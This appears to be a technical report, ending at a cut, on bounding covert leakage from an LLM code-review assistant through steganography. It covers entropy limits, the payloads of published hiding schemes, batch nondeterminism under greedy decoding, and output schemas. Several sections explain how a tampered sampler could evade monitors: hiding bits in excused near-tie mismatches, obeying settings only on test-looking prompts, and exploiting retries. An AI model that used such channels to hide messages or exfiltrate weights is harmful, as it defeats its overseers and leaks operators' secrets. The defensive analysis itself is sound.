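Different token sequences can produce the same text. For example, a model may write "mistrust" as one token or as "mis" followed by "trust" (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography*). If the sender encoded something in that choice, the receiver couldn't recover it from the text.

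The limit for such a receiver is therefore the entropy of the visible string. Feng and colleagues derive it by writing φ(s) for the string that a token sequence s produces. The probability of a string v is the total probability of all the sequences that produce it:

P(v) = Σ P(s), summed over every s with φ(s) = v

A perfectly secure scheme must leave the distribution of text unchanged, so its strings must also appear with these probabilities. By Shannon's source coding theorem, the average number of hidden bits per answer can't exceed the entropy of that distribution:

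hidden bits per answer ≤ H(V) = −Σ_v P(v) log₂ P(v)

The limit per token is H(V) divided by the average number of tokens in an answer. If Y is the visible string actually sent, the three-line proof in the previous section gives a limit of the same form, even without perfect security.

The tokens determine the string, so the entropy of the token sequence S splits into two parts:

H(S) = H(V) + H(S|V)

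The second part is the uncertainty about how the model divided a known string into tokens. Suppose that at one point the model writes "doubt" with probability 0.5, "mistrust" as one token with probability 0.45, and "mistrust" as two tokens with probability 0.05. The token sequences have an entropy of 1.23 bits, but the reader sees only two words, each with probability 0.5, so the visible text has an entropy of one bit.

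Counting tokens thus gives too high a figure, which is the safe error for a defender. The correction applies only when the receiver sees just the finished text. Some services return token identifiers or deliver an answer in pieces that show the token boundaries, in which case the receiver may be able to use the full H(S).

In practice the overcount seems to be small. Feng and colleagues had Llama3-8B continue English film reviews from IMDb, and Qwen2.5-7B continue Chinese comments from the review site Douban. They used 50 opening passages for each model and hid 100 messages per passage at each setting. Their scheme, which the receiver can decode from the text alone, carried 94 to 100% as many bits as the same encoders did when they ignored the ambiguity. The loss is small because the model's next-token distribution is almost the same however the earlier words were split into tokens. Across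 1,000 ambiguous cases per model, the median Jensen–Shannon divergence between these distributions was 0.003, where zero means they are identical.

On the English reviews with the 128 most likely tokens available, an earlier secure method carried 0.95 bits per token, compared with 2.66 for the new one. A defender who had treated the older result as a practical ceiling would have underestimated the capacity for hidden messages by a factor of almost three.

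### Entropy per token in real models

Published entropy measurements differ widely by model and task. Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, measured ordinary sampling from three open models of about 7 billion parameters, using the kind of instructions people give chatbots. Yang and colleagues cover more tasks but report a "branching factor", the number of equally likely next tokens that would have the same average entropy. The table converts a branching factor of B to log₂ B bits per token.

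| Model | Text | Sampling | Bits per token | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Replies to instructions | Temperature 1, all tokens | 0.62 | Pang and Bai |
| Mistral v0.3 | Replies to instructions | Temperature 1, all tokens | 0.82 | Pang and Bai |
| Qwen2 | Replies to instructions | Temperature 1, all tokens | 1.56 | Pang and Bai |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Worked answers to science and maths questions | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 | 0.30 | Yang and colleagues |
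| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Worked answers to science and maths questions | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 | 0.36 | Yang and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Worked answers to science and maths questions | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 | 0.39 | Yang and colleagues |
| Openly published chat-training series, final stage | Short stories | Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 1.12 | Yang and colleagues |

The assumed 0.4 bits per token is about right for the technical answers, the closest match here to code review, but would be too low for general chat at temperature 1. At the rates Pang and Bai measured, the assistant's daily output would have between about 230 and 585 kilobytes of entropy instead of 150. The technical answers were generated at a lower temperature and with unlikely tokens excluded. Both settings reduce entropy, so the type of task alone doesn't explain the gap.

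Pang and Bai's entropy figures need some caution because the formula they print weights each sampled token's surprisal by its probability, which would count the probabilities twice and give too low a result. But the figures appear to be ordinary entropies, since they are close to what the separately reported payloads and shares of surprisal imply.

Entropy measurements also vary from run to run. Pang and Bai generated text with ordinary sampling and with eight hiding schemes that are all supposed to leave the model's distribution unchanged. Yet the entropy they measured for Llama 3 ranged from 0.62 to 0.79 bits per token. Each test used 1,000 samples, and the published table gives no error bars for entropy. If the schemes work as claimed, chance and the choice of prompts alone can produce differences of nearly 30%.

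The branching factor is also hard to compare between model families, because it is an average per token and one model may split a sentence into more tokens than another. The problem remains even though the thesis *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which includes a version of Yang and colleagues' study, calls the measure "token-invariant". Yang and colleagues treat the size of differences between families as only a rough pattern. For the leakage budget, the total entropy per answer is safer to compare.

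### Whether entropy is falling

Training a model to follow instructions makes its text more predictable. Yang and colleagues compared models before and after this training and found that it typically divided the branching factor by 2 to 5, which lowers entropy by about 1 to 2.3 bits per token. The drop could be larger at the start of an answer, for example from a branching factor of 12 (3.6 bits) to 1.2 (0.26 bits).

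They also followed story writing through an openly published series of training stages. The branching factor fell from 4.05 (2.02 bits per token) to 2.35 (1.23 bits) after the model learned from example answers, and then to 2.17 (1.12 bits) after it learned from people's preferences between answers. But in the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, another open model, preference training reduced the branching factor more than training on example answers did. A variant of preference training that repeatedly collected new judgments on the model's latest outputs kept more variety.

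Reinforcement learning can push entropy lower still. It makes successful answers more likely, which concentrates probability on fewer alternatives. In one training run in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. If those figures are in nats, that is a drop from 0.27 to 0.10 bits per token. According to *STARE* (2026), existing studies confirm that such collapses are common, and raising the sampling temperature only delays them.

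Entropy won't necessarily keep falling with every new model. Developers have a reason to prevent a collapse, because a model that stops trying alternatives also stops learning. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) and *STARE* are part of a growing literature on keeping entropy up during training. The runs in *What Broke & Why* include an explosion of entropy as well as the collapse.

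Evidence about successive generations of models is weaker. In *Shifting-Merging*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2025) saw a downward trend in entropy across three models released between June 2023 and February 2024. But entropy rose from 1.72 bits per token in ChatGLM2, the oldest, to 2.42 in Llama 2, released a month later, before falling to 1.60 in Mistral. The trend therefore depends mostly on the fall from Llama 2 to Mistral. In Pang and Bai's tests, Qwen2 had more than twice the entropy of Llama 3, though the two were released within months of each other.

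Ziegler, Deng and Rush (2019), in *Neural Linguistic Steganography*, used GPT-2, an early model with no instruction training, to continue news articles. At temperature 1, they could hide about 4 bits per word with almost no change to the model's distribution, well above the rates for today's chat replies. But Feng and colleagues hid up to 2.82 bits per token when Llama3-8B continued film reviews, and the rate per word is higher because a word is often more than one token. Much of the apparent decline since 2019 probably comes from the move to chat and from instruction training, and less from the models' age.

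Total entropy may rise even where entropy per token falls. In Yang and colleagues' tests, models trained to reason step by step had lower entropy than ordinary chat models at the same position in an answer, but they also write much more. At 0.30 bits per token, 2,000 tokens of visible reasoning have 600 bits of entropy, five times as much as one of the code reviews. The measurements here come from open models well behind the current frontier, so they can't replace a measurement of the model in use.

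### What published schemes have carried

Newer hiding schemes come close to the entropy limit, though older ones fell well short of it. In Pang and Bai's comparison, METEOR, the first practical provably secure scheme for language models, used 54 to 63% of the available information, and the basic version of DISCOP, a later scheme, used 40 to 48%. The table gives the best results from two newer schemes, Pang and Bai's list-decoding scheme and ShiMer, which Bai and colleagues introduced in *Shifting-Merging*.

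| Scheme | Model | Entropy, bits per token | Payload, bits per token | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List decoding | Llama 3 | 0.672 | 0.673 | 99.2% |
| List decoding | Mistral v0.3 | 0.804 | 0.793 | 98.4% |
| List decoding | Qwen2 | 1.591 | 1.597 | 99.1% |
| ShiMer | ChatGLM2-6B | 1.744 | 1.710 | 98.0% |
| ShiMer | Llama 2 | 2.405 | 2.368 | 98.4% |
| ShiMer | Mistral | 1.598 | 1.396 | 87.4% |

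Pang and Bai used prompts from InstructWild, a collection of instructions written by chatbot users, and sampled from the full vocabulary at temperature 1, with a maximum of 800 tokens. They found no decoding errors in 1,000 samples, and a trained detector did little better than chance. For ShiMer, Bai and colleagues generated 10,000 passages per test, each longer than 100 tokens, and sampled from the 100 most likely tokens.

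In two rows the payload is slightly larger than the entropy. This is consistent with the bound, because the entropy is an average over possible continuations, while Pang and Bai calculate the share from the surprisal of the text the scheme happened to produce. A batch of text can by chance have somewhat more surprisal than entropy, and averaging the ratios for each text can add a further discrepancy.

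ShiMer's results vary more than its first two rows suggest. It used a smaller share of the available information on Mistral, where the probabilities were more concentrated. When Pang and Bai tested the scheme, under the spelling Shimmer, it used only 72 to 84%, close to the 70 to 84% that Bai and colleagues measured without one of their refinements. List decoding stayed above 98% on all three models, including at the low entropy of Llama 3, so when entropy falls, the defender can no longer count on schemes also becoming less efficient.

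At 99%, a tampered sampler in the code-review assistant could send nearly 149 of the 150 kilobytes a day. The experiments assume that the receiver has the secret key and the same token probabilities as the sender, which requires the model and the full prompt. An outsider who reads the comments but has never seen the reviewed file couldn't decode the message with these schemes as they stand. The company could rely on that obstacle only as long as the files stay private and no one designs a scheme that works without them.

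Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping*, report about three times the payload of METEOR and DISCOP on the same models. They measure payload as the length of the secret message relative to the length of the text. Their scheme first compresses the message with a language model, while the older schemes in the comparison used only a simpler form of compression. A message that compresses well has less entropy than its length in bits, so part of the gain comes from counting the message's length rather than its entropy.

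The scheme also departs from the model's own probabilities when it picks tokens, which can raise the entropy of the output above that of innocent text. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved it secure. The three detectors they trained were right between 49 and 57% of the time, but used only the text. An overseer with a clean copy of the model could run a much stronger test by checking the token probabilities directly.

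## Greedy and low-temperature decoding

The best hiding schemes use nearly all the entropy in a model's text, so a defender who wants a smaller leak has to reduce the entropy. The simplest way is to lower the temperature. At temperature zero, decoding is greedy, so a given prompt should have only one possible answer.

### What cooling does to entropy

Dividing the logits by T raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. In the earlier example, "safe" at 0.9 and "fine" at 0.1 have a ratio of 9 to 1 and an entropy of 0.469 bits. At T = 0.5 the ratio rises to 81 to 1 and the entropy drops to 0.095 bits. At T = 2 the ratio falls to 3 to 1 and the entropy rises to 0.811 bits.

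If the two tokens are exactly tied, the ratio of their probabilities is 1, and 1 to any power is still 1. A tie therefore keeps its full bit of entropy at every temperature above zero, and a near-tie loses very little.

| Probabilities at T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.811 bits | 0.469 bits | 0.095 bits | 0.0003 bits |
| 0.52 and 0.48 | 1.000 bits | 0.999 bits | 0.995 bits | 0.972 bits |
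| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

For any number of tokens, the rate of change is

dH/dT = Var(z) / T³

where H is in nats and Var(z) is the variance of the logits, weighted by the tokens' probabilities at that temperature. Tied tokens have equal logits, so the variance is zero and cooling has no effect.

Suppose each of the code-review assistant's 300-token answers contains 40 exact ties, 171 choices like "safe" or "fine", and 89 certain tokens. Each answer then has about 120 bits of entropy at T = 1. At T = 0.5 it would have 56 bits, 40 from the ties and 16 from the other choices. A defender who applied the fivefold reduction from the two-word example to the whole answer would expect only 24 bits, because that example doesn't include ties, which lowering the temperature leaves unchanged. Even at T = 0.2, each answer would have 40 bits, which adds up to 50 kilobytes a day.

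Lowering the temperature can raise the entropy of a whole answer, even though it can't raise the entropy of a single choice. Suppose the assistant starts a long list of made-up names with probability 0.6 and gives a fixed reply otherwise, and the list contains 100 choices between two equally likely options. The answer has 61 bits of entropy at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the list becomes more likely, and the total rises to 70 bits. This is an extreme case, but it shows why the company should repeat its entropy measurement at the new temperature instead of scaling the old figure.

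Truncation also reduces entropy unevenly. Top-p at 0.8 keeps only "safe" from the 0.9 and 0.1 pair, which removes all of the pair's entropy, but it keeps both tokens when they are tied. Top-k with k = 2 changes neither pair, and k = 1 is the same as greedy decoding. Truncation never raises the entropy of a single choice, and top-k also caps it at log₂ k, which is 5.3 bits for k = 40.

Only temperature zero removes the randomness from ties, because the sampler then needs a fixed rule for choosing between equal scores. Even then, greedy decoding removes only the sampling term H(Y|X,S,R) of the earlier identity. The text can still depend on private input, and the lack of sampling noise may even make a model's own signal clearer.

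### Why temperature zero is not fully deterministic

On ordinary servers, numerical nondeterminism often makes even greedy answers differ from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example of how the order of additions can change a sum. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

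Thinking Machines Lab shows that the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time, and so does a model's whole computation if the server receives exactly the same set of requests. A common explanation for varying outputs in greedy decoding, that a graphics processor's cores finish in an unpredictable order, is therefore mostly wrong for language models.

A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size varies with how busy the server is, which a user can't control. The server's kernels, the small programs that run on the graphics processor, choose how to divide up their sums according to that size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. For a batch of one, the kernel may split the work between two processor units and compute (a + b) + (c + d). For a batch of four, each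 unit already has enough to do, so the kernel adds a, b, c and d in turn. The two results can differ in their last digits.

Mixture-of-experts models add another source of variation. In these models, a router sends each token through a few of many smaller networks, called experts. Rinberg and colleagues note that the routing can depend on server load and on tiny numerical differences. If rounding changes the choice of expert, the token goes through different weights, so the effect can be much larger than a change in the last digit.

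These differences matter only if they change which token ranks first, so they mostly affect near-ties. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model on the same text alone and in batches of 32. In float16, a 16-bit number format, the top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%). At all 62, the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart, so the two tokens' probabilities relative to each other were closer than about 51 to 49. Only 4.3% of all positions had a gap this small.

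The number format strongly affects how many changes occur. In another run of the same size, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 45 changes with float16, 320 with bfloat16, and none with 32-bit numbers. Bfloat16, which many servers use, is also 16 bits long but rounds eight times as coarsely as float16.

Larger models show similar rates. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested five open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on maths and programming problems in bfloat16, and found that between 0.3 and 1.3% of tokens changed with the batch size. It counted only positions up to the first difference between two runs, because after that the model is continuing a different text.

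Because one changed token can alter everything after it, even a low rate of changes per token affects many answers. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests on school maths problems, 53.8% of the answers generated in a batch of 32 differed somewhere from those generated in a batch of one. Thinking Machines Lab gave a model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different 1,000-token answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

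A company that tests its own server should vary both the batch size and the length of the text. On one model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no numerical differences for texts of 512 tokens, whatever the batch size. At 384 tokens, however, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two logits at more than half of the positions, so testing only at 512 tokens would have made the server look deterministic.

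### How much room the noise leaves

The noise itself adds little entropy. The Feynman answers came in 80 versions, so their entropy was at most log₂ 80 = 6.3 bits. It was at least 3.7 bits, because the most common version made up 7.8% of the answers. Spread over 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.004 to 0.006 bits per token, under 2% of the 0.4 bits per token assumed for the code-review assistant.

A bigger risk comes from the allowance an overseer has to make for noise. Suppose the overseer checks answers against a clean copy of the model and excuses any mismatch where the top two tokens are close enough for rounding to swap them. A tampered sampler can then hide one bit at each of these positions by choosing between the two tokens.

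Chu and colleagues' results suggest how many such positions there are. For each model, they looked for the smallest threshold on the gap between the top two logits at which rechecking only the positions below it made every test answer repeatable. This meant rechecking 18.56% of positions for Llama-3.1-8B, or about 56 in a 300-token review, and 49.5% for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, or about 148. Excusing every mismatch below that threshold would let the sampler hide up to 148 bits per answer, more than the 120 bits available through ordinary sampling.

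Counting mismatches closes most of this gap. In honest runs on maths problems, 0.48% of Llama-3.1-8B's tokens changed, which would be about 1.4 per review. A sampler that kept to this average could still hide about 10 bits per review by choosing which of the 56 close positions to change, or 12 kilobytes a day across the whole deployment.

The overseer also has to look at which token replaced the expected one. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a mismatched token could be any in the vocabulary, so it can carry up to 16.6 bits, as much as a random token. In Chu and colleagues' tests of the Llama and Qwen chat models, the expected token was always among the other run's top three, so the overseer could treat any lower-ranked token as suspicious. This rule would cause false alarms with the reasoning model, where about a tenth of the changes involved a token outside the top 50.

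### Making greedy decoding repeatable

If honest runs always gave the same tokens, the overseer would not have to excuse any mismatches. Thinking Machines Lab made all 1,000 Feynman answers identical by using batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

The fixed order slows generation because a kernel can no longer choose the fastest way to divide up each job. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the usual kernels and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. A better attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than with the usual kernels. The developers of SGLang, another popular program for running models, soon added a deterministic mode based on this work (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025).

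The slowdown can be much greater on large models. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels cut a server's output by up to 74%. In one test with 32 requests, a decoding step took 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4.

Several projects in 2026 looked for faster methods. Zhao and colleagues noticed that most ordinary kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size doesn't change. Their system, CoRun, processes each prompt alone and then pads every batch to one fixed size while generating text, so it can keep most of the faster kernels. The step that had taken 88.4 milliseconds took 32.6 with CoRun, and total output was 15 to 324% higher than with batch-invariant kernels. They prove that other users' requests can't affect the answer, provided that the hardware, software, number format and division of the model among processors stay the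 same. An overseer who reruns answers on different hardware therefore can't expect an exact match.

*LLM-42* (2026) has the server generate tokens quickly with ordinary kernels, check them with a deterministic calculation, and roll back if the results differ. Chu and colleagues checked only close positions, as described above, which roughly halved the delay from checking on two of their models. But they chose each threshold by testing, so their result, unlike CoRun's proof, doesn't rule out a mismatch on a new prompt.

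Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to remove near-ties by training the model to widen the gap between its top two tokens. The share of answers that differed between batch sizes fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. A defender still could not treat every mismatch as tampering. They found no changes in 32,640 positions when they ran the model with 32-bit numbers, but they estimate that this takes about twice the memory and computing.

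*Vosti* (2026) explains that a fault in the server's scheduler or its cache of earlier calculations can change the answer even if every kernel adds in a fixed order, because the scheduler and cache decide what the kernels receive. A company should therefore test the complete server under varying load before concluding that a mismatch means tampering.

### What greedy decoding costs in quality

Greedy decoding can make a model get stuck repeating itself. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which each repetition makes the next one more likely. Once another repetition is the most likely continuation, a greedy sampler keeps choosing it until the output reaches the length limit.

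Looping is worst in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave open reasoning models problems from a school maths competition and counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. QwQ-32B, the best of the larger models, looped in only 4%. At temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on QwQ-32B's output, looped on 51% of the hardest problems but only 13% of the easiest.

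Pipis and colleagues attribute part of the looping to steps that a model has not learned properly. Suppose a good solution moves forward with probability 0.7 and returns to an earlier step with probability 0.3. If the model can't distinguish the right way forward from four wrong ones, it splits the 0.7 equally among all five, giving each 0.14. Going back is then the most likely single step, so greedy decoding always chooses it. Sampling at temperature 1 still moves forward 70% of the time, though usually in a wrong direction.

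This is why raising the temperature reduces looping but doesn't cure it, and Pipis and colleagues call temperature a "stopgap". In the same experiments, loops largely disappeared at higher temperatures, but the smaller models still wrote much longer responses than the larger ones.

The evidence on accuracy is less clear. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that many studies have found that the decoding method affects reasoning and accuracy, but also cites opposing evidence from Renze (2024). According to the paper, developers usually recommend temperatures of 0.6 to 1 for reasoning models.

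A code-review assistant without a reasoning step might lose little at low temperature, since Pipis and colleagues found that several ordinary chat models rarely looped. The open models they tested are much less capable than today's best models, so the looping rates are a poor guide to newer ones. The company should compare its own model's reviews at both settings, especially on difficult files.

Greedy decoding also removes variety. A programmer who asks for a second review of the same file will get the first one again, including any mistakes. The company also can no longer generate several reviews and keep the best.

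With a reasoning model, the decoding setting has to apply to the reasoning as well as the answer. If the model reasons at temperature 1 and writes only the final review greedily, different chains of thought can lead to different reviews. A tampered sampler could then influence the review through the reasoning, even though every token of the review would pass a check that takes the reasoning as given.

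### Whether the setting is available and in force

Many commercial interfaces no longer let customers choose greedy decoding. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. LiteLLM makes a tool that connects programs to many models, and its guide *GPT-6 Astra* says that OpenAI's flagship model does not accept a temperature setting while reasoning is on. OpenAI's own *GPT-6 Astra* lists reasoning levels from "low" to "max", with no setting to turn reasoning off.

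Google still offers the temperature setting for Gemini 3, but its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends keeping it at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly in complex maths and reasoning. For customers of the leading closed models, greedy decoding is therefore mostly unavailable or inadvisable. Companies that run open models themselves can still use it, as can the developers of closed models, who control their own samplers.

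A service that accepts a temperature setting may not apply it. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A customer who sent a temperature of zero would get normally sampled text and no error message.

A simple test for greedy decoding is to send the same prompt many times. Under greedy decoding, most answers should start identically and diverge, if at all, at the few points where the top tokens are almost equally likely. With an entropy of 0.4 bits per token, ordinary sampling would almost never produce the same first 100 tokens twice. The prompts should have many possible good answers, since a question with one obvious reply will look deterministic at any temperature.

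Repeating prompts will reveal a setting that the service ignores, but a tampered sampler could follow the setting whenever a prompt looks like a test. The company should therefore also check the answers that users actually received. It runs a clean copy of the model over the prompt and the delivered answer, and checks whether each delivered token is the one with the highest score. Because the model scores each token based on the delivered text before it, one harmless mismatch doesn't make every later token look wrong. The company can then compare the number and size of the mismatches with those from untampered runs on the same server.

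*DiFR* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to check open models. The overseer needs its own copy of the model's weights, so a customer of a closed model can't run the check. At temperature zero, the overseer needs no cooperation from the service that runs the model, but at higher temperatures it also needs the seed. The method reliably detected sampling errors, and it detected 4-bit compression of the weights almost perfectly within 300 output tokens.

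## Restricting the output format

Greedy decoding removes the sampler's random choices, but a model can still signal by making its answers depend on a file that only it has read. A restricted format limits hidden messages sent by either method. If the code-review assistant may only fill in a short form, the number of ways to fill it in limits how much information an answer can carry, and the company can calculate that number without running a model.

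### Counting the possible answers

Suppose a checker lets through only N different answers. Let P be the probability distribution of the answers that the receiver sees, and U the distribution in which all N are equally likely. Then

log₂ N − H(Y) = D(P‖U) ≥ 0

A KL divergence is never negative, so the entropy of the answer, and with it the number of hidden bits, can't exceed log₂ N.

This limit holds whoever the sender is. The total entropy is the sum of the sampling entropy and the information the answer carries about private input, so that sum can't exceed log₂ N. A tampered sampler can raise the entropy of free text far above the 120 bits of an untampered one, but it can't add answers to the checker's list.

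Suppose the code-review assistant now returns only a verdict with four possible values, a severity from 1 to 5 and a line number from 1 to 500. That allows 4 × 5 × 500 = 10,000 answers, or 13.3 bits. If the assistant can write the three fields in any order, the six possible orders add log₂ 6 = 2.6 bits.

The honest entropy is probably lower than 13.3 bits, since most reviews won't be spread evenly over all the verdicts and lines. The company could measure it the same way as for free text. But a tampered sampler can use all 10,000 answers equally often, so only the number of possible answers gives a safe limit.

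The company needs a program separate from the sender to read each finished answer and block anything not on the list, because a tampered sampler can ignore a format it is supposed to enforce. Retries after a rejection can also leak information. If the assistant may retry up to three times, and the receiver can tell the number of attempts from the delay, that number can carry another two bits.

Only what the receiver sees counts towards the limit. The company could keep a written explanation for its own programmers and show outsiders only the three fields, as long as nobody copies the explanation into something outsiders can read.

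### How small leaks add up

At 13.3 bits an answer, 10,000 answers a day can carry about 133,000 bits, or 16.6 kilobytes. Free ordering of the fields would raise this to 19.8 kilobytes. The restricted format cuts the daily limit to about a ninth of the original 150 kilobytes. At this limit, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 165,000 years. But a 512-bit encryption key fits in 39 answers, and a day's output can carry 259 of them.

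Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, states that if message t in a conversation reveals at most b_t bits about a secret, given all the earlier messages, then the whole conversation reveals at most the sum of the b_t. This follows from the chain rule for mutual information. The limit holds even if the sender adapts each message to the earlier ones, because each b_t is conditional on them.

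In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an "Oracle", an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assume it may be arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it. Their low-bandwidth Oracle can choose only from a list of answers that its overseers believe are safe. In the most extreme version, it answers one question with yes or no, which is one bit.

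Armstrong and O'Rourke worry about manipulation, so they care about the content of the list as well as its length. They suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter messages. A leak of secret data has no such threshold, because the receiver can collect a key one bit at a time.

The two problems look more alike once there are several answers. Suppose the overseers are confident that no 5-bit message is dangerous, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one Oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the two Oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message, even if each half is safe alone. They propose checking and rewarding each answer before asking for the next. They also require that a single Oracle care only about the reward for its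 next answer, since otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over several answers.

A company worried about leaks can't assume such short-sightedness, because a tampered sampler will follow whatever plan its author gave it. The company has to allow for the total.

One way to do this is to give each receiver a budget of hidden bits that refills at a fixed rate. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a filter for outgoing messages that works this way. A scanner estimates how much a suspicious message could hide, and the filter delays or blocks messages when the budget runs out. A stricter filter would deduct the full 13.3 bits for every code review, whether or not it looked suspicious.

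By that strict accounting, a small format achieves little by itself. To keep an outsider from collecting 512 bits in less than a year, the company could show him at most one review every nine or ten days. Counting bits is more useful when the receiver sees few answers or the secret is very large.

### Bits the task needs and bits left free

The 13.3 bits include the information the company wants the assistant to deliver. If a file has an obvious flaw on line 212, an honest assistant has to report that line, and a dishonest one risks getting caught if it reports another. The sender can choose only among answers the overseer would accept.

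Suppose the overseer would accept only one verdict for this file, either of two severities, and any of the four lines that the faulty statement covers. That leaves 1 × 2 × 4 = 8 acceptable answers, so log₂ 8 = 3 bits are free and the other 10.3 are needed for the task. If every review were like this, there would be 30,000 free bits a day, and a 512-bit key would take 171 answers instead of 39.

Tailor gives a lower bound on leakage. If the rules permit M different answers and give no basis for choosing between them, and the sender can use that choice to signal M equally likely states with almost no decoding errors, the answer reveals about log₂ M bits. Tightening the syntax doesn't lower this bound as long as the M meanings remain available.

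In a text version of the preprint, Theorem 4.4 has the leakage strictly greater than log₂ M. That can't be right, because a choice among M answers has at most log₂ M bits of entropy. The sign may be a damaged "greater than or equal to", since a step in the appendix also has a strict inequality where equality should be possible. With no decoding errors, the leakage is exactly log₂ M. If the receiver errs with probability ε, Fano's inequality gives

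leakage ≥ log₂ M − h(ε) − ε log₂(M − 1)

For eight answers and a 1% error rate, this is 2.89 bits.

The saving from 13.3 bits to 3 is real only if someone checks the answers. An overseer who never looks at the files can't distinguish the eight acceptable reviews from the other 9,992. Even an overseer who checks everything has to tolerate honest mistakes. If a fraction e of reviews may be wrong, the limit for a sampler whose message has nothing to do with the file becomes

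h(e) + (1 − e) log₂ M + e log₂(N − M)

With e = 5%, M = 8 and N = 10,000, this comes to 3.8 bits. The tolerated mistakes add 0.8 bits per answer, or a kilobyte a day.

Checking only a sample takes less work. Tailor's formula for random audits gives the chance of missing every invalid record as (1 − f)^m, where f is the fraction of accepted records that are invalid and m is the number the auditor examines. For example, a sender who puts false values in 1% of reviews has a 5% chance of escaping an audit of 300. But those 100 false reviews a day could carry 1,329 bits, enough for two encryption keys, so the audit has to happen before much of the output leaves the company. The formula also assumes that honest reviews are never wrong. If 5% are, the auditor will find mistakes even when the sender is honest and will have to judge whether there are too many.

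Some questions have no right answer to check against. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of an Oracle that names the company whose shares will perform best next week. If investors act on the prediction, it may come true whichever company the Oracle picks. They regard such questions as the worst ones to ask because the Oracle then determines the outcome. Such questions also make leaks harder to limit, because with 500 possible companies, nearly all of the answer's 9 bits could carry a hidden message.

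Tailor's experiments give some evidence that tasks leak more when they allow a larger number of acceptable answers. The experiments used small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and compared how often a trained decoder guessed a hidden state correctly with how often the best blind guess was correct. The decoder's advantage was 0.35 for both planning and negotiation, 0.13 for tool use, 0.04 for group decisions and 0.02 for summaries.

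Summaries can vary in wording, so the low figure for them shows how much the result depends on the decoder. Tailor's results for a plain schema are similar. The decoder's advantage fell from 0.315 with unrestricted messages to zero with the schema, while a combined score for usefulness rose from 0.705 to 0.900. But a schema still lets a sender choose between valid answers, so by Tailor's theorem an advantage of zero can only mean that this decoder failed to find the signal. In a separate test with an adaptive attacker, the highest decoder advantage was 0.05, but the worst leakage estimate was 2.585 bits, the same as a free choice among six options. Tailor's paper is a single-author preprint and the tests are the author's own, so its theorems, which readers can check, deserve more weight than its measurements.

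When several answers are equally good, a rule can pick one. The company could require the assistant to report the first line of the faulty statement and the higher of two plausible severities. This would reduce the eight acceptable reviews to one, as long as the overseer can tell which lines and severities were candidates. Where no natural rule exists, public randomness can break the tie, as the next section explains.

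### What a schema leaves open

A schema is a machine-readable list of the fields an answer must have and the values each may take. Two answers can satisfy the same schema and mean the same thing but still differ in their exact text. In JSON, a common format for structured data, the fields can come in any order, with any number of spaces between them.

The usual remedy is a canonical form, a rule under which answers with the same content have exactly the same characters. The table lists what can vary in the code-review assistant's answers if the schema is loose, and how to prevent each variation.

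| Left open | Example | How to close it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key order | Three fields, 2.6 bits | Sort the keys | Nothing |
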